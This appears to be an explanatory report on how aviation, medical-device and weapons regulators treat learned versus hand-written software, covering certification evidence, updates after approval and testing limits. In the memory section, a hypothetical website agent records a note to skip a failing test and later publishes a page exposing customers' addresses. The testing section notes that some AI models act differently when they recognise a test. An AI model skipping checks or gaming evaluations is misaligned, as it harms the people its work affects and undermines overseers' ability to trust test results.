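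Both versions of the munition should go through the functional review, because both perform targeting tasks. The extra scrutiny thus depends mainly on what the software does rather than on whether it was trained. Reviewers would still have to ask for different evidence about each seeker.

Australia has separate rules for AI. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they study, develop or acquire AI for a weapon. The advice must determine whether the weapon needs an Article 36 review and, if so, at what stages. The policy also requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. Developers of an image classifier can record which picture produced which answer, but they may not be able to trace why.

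Britain's JSP 936 directive applies to AI whether or not it acts alone. It describes AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them. Like the withdrawn 2017 doctrine, it also contrasts autonomous systems with automated ones that "only perform pre-programmed actions", but this distinction now has little effect on how the directive applies.

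Projects with greater ethical risk, which assessors rate by impact and likelihood, need approval from more senior officials. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Britain applies the directive to projects that use AI, makes it stricter as the risk rises, and asks for special evidence about learned components.

JSP 936 requires projects to seek legal advice from the start and to analyse how people and machines share tasks, partly as evidence for legal reviews. It does not replace the Article 36 review or list acceptable systems. In 2022, when a member of the House of Lords asked about guidance on particular weapons, the minister also referred to Article 36 (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

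In November 2024, the ministry called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Even if projects follow the directive fully, it might not cover the munition with the written radar rule, because that munition arguably contains no AI. Reviewers would then have to discover through the legal review and ordinary software safety checks that the munition could attack merchant ships.

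## How aircraft software certification treats learned components

Article 36 leaves each weapons reviewer to decide what evidence is enough. Aviation regulators settled that question for ordinary software decades ago, and their current standard, DO-178C, sets more objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Its methods assume that people wrote the software to meet stated requirements. A trained network isn't written that way, so regulators have spent several years working out which methods still apply and what should replace the others.

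### From a requirement to a tested line of code

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after touchdown and press its wheels onto the runway. If they all rose in flight, the aircraft would suddenly lose much of its lift, so their control software would probably be Level A, the strictest level. In simplified form, a team following DO-178C would develop the software in five steps.

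1. Engineers write high-level requirements that state what the software must do, such as "extend the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground".
2. They refine these into low-level requirements that a programmer can code from without further information. "On the ground" might become "the landing gear is compressed or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots".
3. Programmers write the code, and engineers record links in both directions. Every requirement leads to the code that implements it, and every piece of code leads back to a requirement.
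4. Testers derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. They try normal inputs, values on either side of each limit, and abnormal inputs such as a dead sensor.
5. Testers measure which parts of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage.

The last step checks the others. If a line of code never ran during testing, the team has missed a test, left out a requirement, or written code that serves no purpose.

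Level C requires tests that run every statement. Level B also requires tests that make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

The spoiler decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

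| Test | Armed? | Gear compressed? | Wheels turning fast? | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | yes | yes | no | extend |
| **2** | no | yes | no | stay down |
| **3** | yes | no | no | stay down |
| **4** | yes | no | yes | extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, and the result changes, so arming independently affects the result. Comparing tests 1 and 3 shows the same for the landing gear, and comparing tests 3 and 4 shows the same for the wheels.

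Suppose a programmer reversed the wheel-speed comparison, so that the code checks for wheel speeds below 72 knots. Test 1 alone runs every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of the decision. The faulty code passes both tests but fails tests 3 and 4, which only the Level A criterion requires.

The method shows that the code does what the requirements state and contains little else. Even complete coverage would not reveal an unsuitable requirement, such as the one in the Warsaw accident.

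### Where the steps fail for a network

Suppose the same team builds a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, using a network trained on labelled pictures. The engineers can still write a high-level requirement, such as a minimum share of aircraft that the system must detect within two kilometres, but not the low-level requirements, because nobody knows how to specify which combinations of pixels represent an aircraft. The training pictures partly replace the low-level requirements, since each label specifies the correct output for one picture. However, even 100,000 labelled pictures don't specify what the network should do with a new one.

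Traceability fails for the same reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a network's weights and so cannot link them to requirements. DO-178C does allow software to read its settings from a separate data file if the developer verifies the file. An engineer can check a wheel-speed limit of 72 knots in such a file, but cannot check a network's weights the same way because no requirement states what each weight should be.

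Testing is still useful for learned components, but each test gives less assurance about untested inputs. If the spoiler code behaves correctly at 71 and 73 knots, a tester who can see that it makes a single comparison has good reason to trust it at 40 and 140. Images have no such threshold to test around, and a network that recognises an aircraft against a grey cloud may miss it against a white one.

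Structural coverage becomes almost useless for learned components. The two-input network described earlier, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, answers "yes" to inputs of 1 and 1, and "no" to inputs of 0 and 1. Those two tests satisfy even MC/DC, because the program contains only one condition.

If training had produced a weight of −0.7 instead of −0.5, the code would be identical, both tests would still give the same answers, and coverage would still be complete. But for inputs of 1 and 1.3, the original network outputs "yes" (0.15) and the altered one outputs "no" (−0.11). Bezzecchi and colleagues say that in a large network every neuron helps process every input, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

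This failure comes from storing behaviour in numbers instead of code, and training is only one way to produce those numbers. Coverage analysis would also fail on a hand-made lookup table with a million entries, because tests can run the few lines of code that read the table without checking most of its entries.

A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, set out these problems in a statement of concerns in April 2021. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes the statement as an analysis of how and why developers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI. The committee later summarised the gap in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. Current standards assume that engineers work from knowledge expressed in requirements, that humans design software for other humans to understand, and that code traces back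 to the functions it serves. With machine learning, the machine develops the detailed design, which nobody can trace directly to those functions.

The statement also raises concerns about gaps in training data, unintended behaviour that ordinary testing may miss, and the effect of statistical outputs on the conventional systems that receive them. EASA and the FAA have endorsed these concerns.

On its *WG-114* page, EUROCAE attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but the committee plans to cover only frozen models at first, and these can be deterministic. The description obscures the difficulty the committee faces, which is that people cannot read a learned model's design.

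### Learning assurance

EASA uses "learning assurance" in place of the methods that fail. It is a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in how a system learned from data. Traditional development follows a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. In a project that ended in 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, extended the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the steps and applies them to a camera system that detects other aircraft.

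The developers begin with ordinary system requirements. They collect and label data to match them, and divide the data into sets for training, validation and testing. Before training, they choose the kinds of network to try, the measures of success and the software tools. During training, they use the validation data to compare candidates. They then evaluate the chosen network on test data they did not use to choose it, and pass its failures on to the safety assessment.

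The second half of the W covers installing the network on the aircraft. Developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones, which can change its answers. They must therefore verify its accuracy again on the aircraft's computer and check its running time and memory use there. An independent check then establishes whether the team used the data properly throughout, before the developers return to the original system requirements.

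Much of the assurance that used to come from readable code now comes from the quality of the data. Developers must define the operational design domain, meaning the exact conditions in which the network has to work, and show that the data cover them. For the camera system, these might include the distance and size of other aircraft, the weather and the position of the sun. Under EASA's guidance, developers also set standards for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and check that the data meet them. They keep records that link each version of the network to the data and training run that produced it. If the camera later misses gliders, an investigator can check whether the training pictures included any.

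EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network might do on new inputs than it did in testing. A simple version comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. If a network makes errors on a share *e* of *n* independent test pictures, its true error rate is at most

*e* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

where *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 pictures, an observed error rate of 2% and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is about 3.5%. Halving the margin of 1.5 percentage points would take four times as many pictures.

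The calculation holds only if the test pictures are a fair sample of those the camera will take in service. It also fails if the team tries 20 networks on the same test pictures and reports the best score, because that score may be due to chance. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any such comparison. A network can meet the limit and still miss every aircraft of a rare type, so EASA also expects tests with small disturbances and unusual conditions.

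EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need technical information about how the network reaches its results, while pilots need a timely indication of what an output means and how far to rely on it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where the network's internal logic is still unclear.

### AI levels and the European rules

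EASA also gives AI a numbered level based on how much authority people give it, which is "autonomy" in the sense of acting without human intervention. These levels are separate from the lettered design assurance levels. EASA (2026) outlined the AI levels for a conference of aviation authorities.

| AI level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
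| **1** | Provides information or helps with a decision | Make the decision |
| **2** | Makes some decisions or acts automatically | Oversee it and can override it |
| **3** | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Step in when alerted, or play no part |

The table does not cover conventional autopilots, although they can fly an airliner for hours. They run on rules that people wrote, so EASA does not treat them as AI. The agency therefore looks first at the technology a system uses, and considers how much authority the system has only if that technology is AI.

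EASA counts some systems built on written rules as AI, along with those that learn their behaviour. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, includes "logic- and knowledge-based" systems such as expert systems. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's newest draft guidance, the agency distinguishes these from traditional programs on much the same ground as the European Commission does. EASA has thus adopted the AI Act's test of inference, along with its difficulties.

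The agency is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications that responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2, including supervised learning, where developers supply the right answers, and unsupervised learning, where the algorithm looks for patterns without them (Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025)). A second proposal will connect these general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields.

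Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA still had not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA released a draft third issue of its guidance (EASA, 2026), with consultation open until 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI, AI Level 3, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that it classifies AI systems by their authority and, "as with classical systems", also adjusts the assurance according to their effect on safety. A network that suggests a radio frequency and one that suggests a route to avoid a collision may both be Level 1 AI, but the second needs much stronger evidence.

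EASA says in its conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and a way to recover from errors. It likewise says that an AI tool used on the ground may not need formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. By that reasoning, a developer could use a language model to write ordinary flight software if engineers verified the code as thoroughly as a colleague's.

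### A joint standard still in draft

The SAE and EUROCAE committee has been working since 2019 on a standard that both American and European regulators could accept, as they accept DO-178C. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

It missed that date. In its annual report published in June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. By late October, the working group's page described it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group expects to publish supporting information and worked examples only in mid-2027.

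The draft presented in 2025 covers frozen models trained by supervised learning, in aircraft and in air traffic management. For aircraft equipment, it goes only up to Level C. It excludes security and human factors, and reinforcement learning would not be covered until a second issue.

Its central idea is the "machine learning constituent", a package containing one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Engineers assess the dangers of the whole system as before, then assign the package its requirements and an assurance level. The package goes through a W-shaped process, with more demanding objectives when the possible harm is greater. DO-178C then applies to the software that runs the model, and a separate existing standard applies to the hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers must check that the finished software still behaves like the trained model after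 integration, because testing the pieces separately cannot show this.

For the aircraft-detecting camera, the package would include the network and the software that resizes pictures for it. If that software squashed wide pictures, distant aircraft might become too thin to recognise, even though the network's weights were unchanged. Treating both parts as one unit makes it less likely that two teams each leave such a fault for the other to catch.

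### Learned components under the existing rules

Developers of low-risk systems may not need to wait for the new standard. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that trained software can meet the Level D objectives. The argument works because Level D omits most of the steps that fail for trained software. Developers do not have to write low-level requirements, review source code against them or measure structural coverage. They mainly have to show that the finished software meets its high-level requirements, which they can do by giving a network inputs and checking its outputs.

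Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through this route with the FAA. The compact network is part of software that suggests the best cruising altitude, and it replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose this function because a poor suggestion would do little harm and the pilot always makes the decision. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and method. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules and set this out in an approved "issue paper", the document the FAA uses for novel questions.

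Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. It provides good evidence of this at Level D, where the existing rules place few requirements on the internals of any software, but almost none at Level C, where developers must write low-level requirements and trace code to them.

The case study *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), by Dmitriev and colleagues, starts with a Level D system that uses a neural network to find and read airport signs in camera images. It then tries to upgrade the system to Level C by using two networks of different design. Aviation's system-level guidance allows a function to reach a given level through two independent parts that each meet the level below, so neither network has to satisfy the Level C objectives that it cannot meet.

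The method depends on the two networks failing independently. If each misreads one sign in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both misread the same sign about once in 10,000 signs. If the errors all come from fog that hides the lettering, both fail about once in 100, and the second network adds nothing. Giving the networks different designs does not remove this risk, because both may have learned from similar pictures. The developers therefore also manage the data with methods specific to machine learning.

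The same approach is harder to use at Level B. Two independent parts would each have to meet Level C, and so would need the low-level requirements and statement coverage that the design avoided. The guidance also permits a Level B part alongside a Level D one, so a developer could pair a network with a conventional monitor that rejects dangerous outputs. That would work for a function whose dangerous outputs a simple rule can describe, such as a command to descend below a safe altitude, but a monitor for misread signs would need to read the signs itself.

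### What the split decides in aviation

Aircraft certification uses the distinction between hand-written and learned components mainly to decide what kind of evidence developers must produce. Both kinds of component undergo the same analysis of the effects of failure and receive an assurance level on the same scale. The developer of a learned component must also provide evidence about data, training and performance on new inputs, because traceability and coverage are not sufficient evidence for it.

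The split also determines which software the new rules cover, but misclassifying a program does little harm. If an assessor wrongly decides that a program is not AI, the developer must still satisfy DO-178C, because any software whose failure could affect safety needs assurance. By contrast, a program that falls outside the AI Act's definition may be exempt from most of that Act's duties.

Whether a component is learned or hand-written should not, in principle, affect how strictly it is certified, but in practice it does, because regulators and the committee have limited how critical a learned component's function can be. EASA's guidance has so far excluded learned components from Levels A and B, the two most critical, and the draft standard does the same. A developer who wants to use a neural network in a Level B function has no agreed way to show that it is safe, however good the test results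 are. EASA told Halldale that the limit on criticality is an initial one.

Such a ceiling can apply oddly to collision avoidance. ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS II system on airliners, looks up its advice in large tables. An optimisation algorithm computed the entries from a model of how aircraft meet, and regulators have accepted the result for use on aircraft. Engineers have also trained neural networks to imitate these tables in far less memory, and the ceiling would apply to those networks but not to the tables. One reason to treat them differently is that an engineer can check that the aircraft carries exactly the approved table, while a network may depart from it between the points at which it was tested. But the numbers in the table are hardly easier to understand than the network's weights.

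### Whether the new methods are weaker

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and says the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. On this view, learning assurance replaces an explanation of how the software works with a record of how carefully people trained it.

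The FAA has a different objection. It is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. A team could label every image correctly, document every training run, and still produce a poor network. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for the deployed model and show that it meets them. These would cover how accurate its outputs are, how large its errors are likely to be, how confident the developer can be in those figures, and how much a small change in input alters the output. The developer would also have to show that the data cover all valid inputs, and consider what the model does with inputs outside its intended conditions.

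DO-178C relies heavily on process too, so the FAA is asking for something that conventional software rarely provides. Learning assurance, by contrast, produces an error rate measured under stated conditions, and an assessor can repeat the measurement with new data. It also requires developers to describe the operating conditions in detail, which might expose a missing requirement that code inspection would never reveal.

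A conventional program that fails one of its requirements has a fault, which the developer must correct or justify. A network's requirement, stated as a measured rate, allows for some errors. In the committee's words, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". If the camera system has to detect 98% of aircraft, it is expected to miss the other 2%, and the rest of the system must keep those misses from causing a collision. That error rate may be acceptable for a camera that supplements the pilot's eyes, but not for spoilers that would rise in flight on 2% of approaches.

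The old methods are also better at finding unintended behaviour. An unexplained function is hard to miss in a program that has been traced and fully covered. A network might respond wrongly to a pattern that appears in none of the test pictures, and coverage figures would not reveal it. EASA responds by confining the network to its declared conditions and monitoring its inputs and its performance in service. According to mefby, the agency accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system and aims to bound the uncertainty instead.

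Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the goal as confidence equal to what conventional processes provide. The ceiling at Level C suggests that neither EASA nor the committee believes this goal has been met for the most dangerous functions, since methods that provided equal confidence would need no ceiling.

EASA's latest draft might relax this caution. Mefby describes a proposal under which an AI system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum. If it applied to hazardous failures, a component with Level C evidence could do a job that normally requires Level B.

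Ordinary certification gives no credit for the accidents a system prevents. There is a reasonable case for giving such credit, since a helicopter without a system that detects power lines may be more dangerous than one whose system sometimes misses them. But the developer would have to prove the benefit before the system had flown much, using the kind of statistical evidence whose adequacy is in dispute.

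## Whether approval can survive later learning

The draft aviation standard covers only frozen models because approval rests on evidence about one version of a system. If the system later changes, that evidence may no longer describe the version in use. The same problem arises well beyond aviation. Changing a single weight reversed some answers of the two-input network described earlier, and continued learning may change millions of weights at a time.

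A rule based on whether a system changes after approval would let a fixed system keep its approval and require more of one that keeps changing. This criterion matches neither meaning of "autonomous". A driverless taxi with frozen networks acts without human intervention and has learned behaviour, but it is as fixed as a light barrier until its maker releases an update. An email filter that adjusts itself whenever its owner marks a message as junk keeps changing, though little depends on it.

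Learning in use can also cause faults that are hard to notice. A network that trains only on recent examples may lose some of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a safety camera that adapts to winter might get worse at recognising people in summer clothes.

A system may even distort its own training data. Suppose hospital software warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors treat such patients early, and most recover. The hospital's records then include many patients who had the warning signs but came to no harm, so further training on those records may teach the software to ignore the signs. Nobody would have decided to make this change, and the excellent test results from before approval would not reflect it.

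### From locked algorithms to planned changes

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, whose models are frozen, from "learning" AI, which continues to learn in operation. Engineers can assess a learned system as one version and each update as another. A learning system has no final version, so a single assessment before it enters service cannot be enough. The roadmap is a plan for developing suitable methods and does not set binding requirements.

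The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, started from a similar distinction and has since moved away from it. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use, and "adaptive" if it changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The definition of "locked" conflates two separate properties, being deterministic and being frozen.

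The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked. A manufacturer that retrained its model might need fresh authorisation each time, which gave it a reason to keep an outdated model. The 2019 paper therefore proposed that manufacturers describe changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve such "predetermined change control plans". The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Once the FDA has authorised a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without another application.

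A plan first describes the specific modifications, including whether software or people will carry them out and whether every device will receive the same version. It must also include a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set beforehand. If an update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each modification, how the protocol controls those risks, and what the modifications might do in combination.

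Plans can cover automatic updates as well as retraining by engineers, so whether a device may change no longer depends on whether its algorithm is locked or adaptive. The manufacturer has to be able to specify the change and show how it will check the result, and the device should stay within its intended use.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

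### An X-ray classifier inside and outside its plan

Consider software that marks chest X-rays showing a possible collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. The version the regulator approved finds 92% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 8% of scans without one. About a tenth of the scans come from portable machines, which produce poorer pictures.

The approved plan lets the company retrain the model twice a year on new scans of adults. Each new version must be tested on scans that the developers have never used. It must detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall and at least 88% on scans from portable machines, with false alarms on no more than 10% of scans that show no collapsed lung. The company later proposes three changes.

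| Proposed change | Do the parameters change? | Test results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrain on 30,000 new scans** | Yes | Finds 94% overall and 91% on portable machines, with 7% false alarms | The company releases the update under the plan |
| **Retrain again, mostly on scans from fixed machines** | Yes | Finds 95% overall but 83% on portable machines, with 7% false alarms | The update fails, and the company keeps the previous version |
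| **Let the released model clear scans that no radiologist will read** | No | The same as for the first update | The change is outside the plan and needs new authorisation |

The second update has the best overall score and would have passed under a plan with only one pass mark. But it would have made results worse for patients on portable machines, who are often too ill to move.

The last change is the most dangerous because no radiologist would catch the 6% of collapsed lungs that the model misses. But it changes no parameters, so a rule that separates fixed models from changing ones would flag the harmless retraining and not the new use.

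The pass marks also have to be set against a fixed baseline. If the plan had allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could have lowered the detection rate from 92% to 87% without breaking any rule. This is a good reason for the FDA to ask about combined effects.

### Weapons that change their own task

The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS has two provisions on changes to autonomous weapons, meaning those that act without human intervention. Under these provisions, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". They should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects.

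The provision on mission parameters applies only to changes that the weapon makes itself, while the provision on reviews covers changes from any source, including an engineer's patch. The text does not define mission parameters, but they presumably include the types of target, the area and the duration. Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack tanks in a valley for an hour, and in flight it learns to classify tracked excavators as tanks. Its orders have not changed, so it has arguably kept to its mission parameters, even though it now endangers construction workers. The provision on reviews fits the case better, but nobody can hold a legal review during the flight.

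Both provisions depend on how big a change must be before it counts. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the chair told delegations on the day before the final session that his revised draft now used "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is not obviously clearer.

Türkiye stated on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that it understands the text to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. It also expects each state to conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

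The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires new testing and evaluation if a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. Senior officials must also approve a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before.

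Only one item on that list concerns software. A weapon with a frozen model may need new approval because the armed forces want to move it from the desert to a city. The retesting rule would be nearly impossible to follow for a weapon that adjusts itself continuously, since every adjustment might require another test. The rule therefore favours weapons that don't learn, or that learn only in batches between missions.

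### When a weapon needs another legal review

Article 36 requires states to review "new" weapons but does not explain when a modified weapon becomes new. Buchan would require another review of a modified weapon only if the change is material. Software that passively defends a state's own networks would need a new review if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan therefore rejects continuous review of AI weapons. He would also require a new review if the state's legal obligations changed, so an approval can lapse even if the weapon stays the same.

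Australia's guide extends the legal review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and into service. Buchan cites a similar view from Copeland, the Australian officer who proposed the functional review, and two co-authors. Buchan also quotes a 2016 document in which British policy is to review a system again after "any change" in its use or capability. Read literally, that is stricter than Buchan's own test.

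The practical difference between the two positions may be small. If a weapon learns in use, someone has to keep checking whether any change is material. Buchan's test avoids repeated legal reviews only if engineers do this checking. Reviewers who follow a weapon throughout its life need not repeat every legal test, because retraining a seeker cannot change what the warhead does to a human body.

A more serious objection is that reviews in the field may come too late. Article 36 applies to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon because its purpose is to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. If lawyers examine learned behaviour only after it appears, the weapon may already have attacked someone in a way no lawyer had considered.

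Reviews in the field can still satisfy Article 36 if each one covers both how the weapon behaves now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. The limits on its learning have to be tighter when what it might learn carries more legal risk. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle is doing the same task more efficiently, and probably needs no further review. But if it could also learn to fire when civilians are closer than the first reviewers assumed, its designers would have to prevent it from learning this, or lawyers would have to assess the change beforehand. The first review therefore has to cover the limits on learning as thoroughly as the weapon's present behaviour.

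This may work for a single gun, but if 200 munitions each learn from their own experience, there will soon be 200 versions, and a test of one will be poor evidence about the others. Reviewers may also have trouble reaching weapons in a combat zone.

The armed forces could instead collect the data from all 200, train one new model at a depot, test it, and install it on every munition. Lawyers could approve such updates in advance, much as the FDA does. They might allow retraining on new pictures of the same missile launchers, provided the new model mistook no more civilian lorries for launchers than the old one did, but require a new review before the munition could be used against bridges. That would solve most of the problem, but only by replacing continuing learning with a series of frozen models.

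### Ordinary patches

Hand-written software changes after approval too. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update contained new data for detecting attacks, and the crash happened because the program tried to read a 21st value where there were only 20, not because of anything it had learned in use.

Evidence can also become outdated while a system is still in development. Boeing changed MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, so that it could move the tail about four times as far in one activation as the original design allowed. Some of the FAA engineers who worked on the approval knew only about the original limit.

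Defenders of the distinction can reply that someone decides when to release a patch, has a chance to test it first, and can withdraw it, as CrowdStrike did within about an hour and a half. When a system keeps learning, there may be no comparable point at which someone decides on a change and can test it.

The reply is sound, but it shifts the criterion to whether anyone examines a change before it takes effect. An untested patch that goes out automatically would then be grouped with continuing learning, and a retrained model that had passed the tests in its plan would be grouped with ordinary software. This criterion is much like the one about acting without a human, except that it applies to the update.

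### A fixed model in changed surroundings

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned of sepsis. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital, and the software was raising too many false alarms. The software had not changed, but the evidence for it came from patients who were no longer typical.

A weapon's surroundings can change within minutes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before a weapon strikes it. The weapon and the bus may look the same as they did when the attack was lawful. This is one reason the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also wants states to test these weapons in realistic and variable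 environments.

A frozen model does make failures easier to investigate. Investigators can run the same version on old and new cases, and if it does worse on the new ones, they know that the cases have changed and the model has not. With a model that keeps learning, they first have to work out which version made the mistake.

Freezing a model after approval makes failures easier to diagnose but does not prevent them. Sometimes the best remedy is to retrain the model, and a regulator who treats every update as a threat may keep an outdated model in use. The distinction between automated and autonomous systems would be more useful if regulators used it to require developers to test changes to systems that learn and to monitor changes in the conditions around systems that do not.

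### Memory and new tools

An AI agent can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its website. A test fails because of a network fault, and the agent saves a note that this test is unreliable and can be skipped. The following week it reads the note, skips the test, and publishes a page that exposes customers' addresses. Its weights have not changed, so under a definition of learning based on parameters, it has learned nothing. Yet an assessor who tested the agent before it wrote the note would not have seen this behaviour.

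New tools can have a similar effect. If the company gives the agent access to its payment system, a mistake that once produced a broken page may now send money to the wrong account.

A regulator could respond by defining the approved system as everything that shapes its behaviour, including its memory, instructions and tools. That would close the gap, but many ordinary systems would then count as changing. A satellite navigation device that downloads road closures changes its advice every few minutes, and few people would want its maker to seek approval for each closure. The regulator would have to decide which changes could do serious harm, and it could not do that by distinguishing fixed systems from changing ones.

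Tools are easier to control than memory. The company can list the permitted tools and test the agent again before adding another, but the agent writes new notes to its memory as it works. The company could require a person to approve each note, bar notes that relax a safety check, or erase the memory after every task, though erasing it would also remove much of the reason for having it.

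## Whether learned behaviour needs a different kind of evidence

An assessor can test a hand-written program and a trained network in the same way, by giving each an input and checking the output. If enough successful tests could show that a system was safe, the assessor would not need to know whether people wrote its behaviour or training produced it. Tests can come close to showing this for systems that can be allowed to fail occasionally, but not for systems that must almost never fail.

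### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of its tasks. It completes one task with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence needs enough tasks that a system this bad would complete them all only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

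The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

A developer needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure to support the claim that its office assistant fails on fewer than one task in 1,000. At 100 tasks a day, that takes a month. If one task fails, the developer needs about 4,740 tasks in total, with no second failure.

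Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years. Yet the limit is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

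The calculation assumes independent trials drawn from real use. A developer who rewords each of 30 questions in 100 ways has 3,000 trials, but they may reveal little more than the original 30. Testing a camera 3,000 times in July doesn't show how well it works in snow. Tests also don't represent real use if a system behaves differently while being tested. Some AI models may do this when they recognise a test, and Volkswagen's hand-written engine software did it during emissions tests.

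The system must also stay the same throughout. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, so a developer who fixes a bug cannot simply count the earlier successes as evidence for the repaired system.

### The limit applies to hand-written code

None of this depends on machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to conventional flight software. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, they calculated that engineers should expect to wait more than a million years to see a single failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

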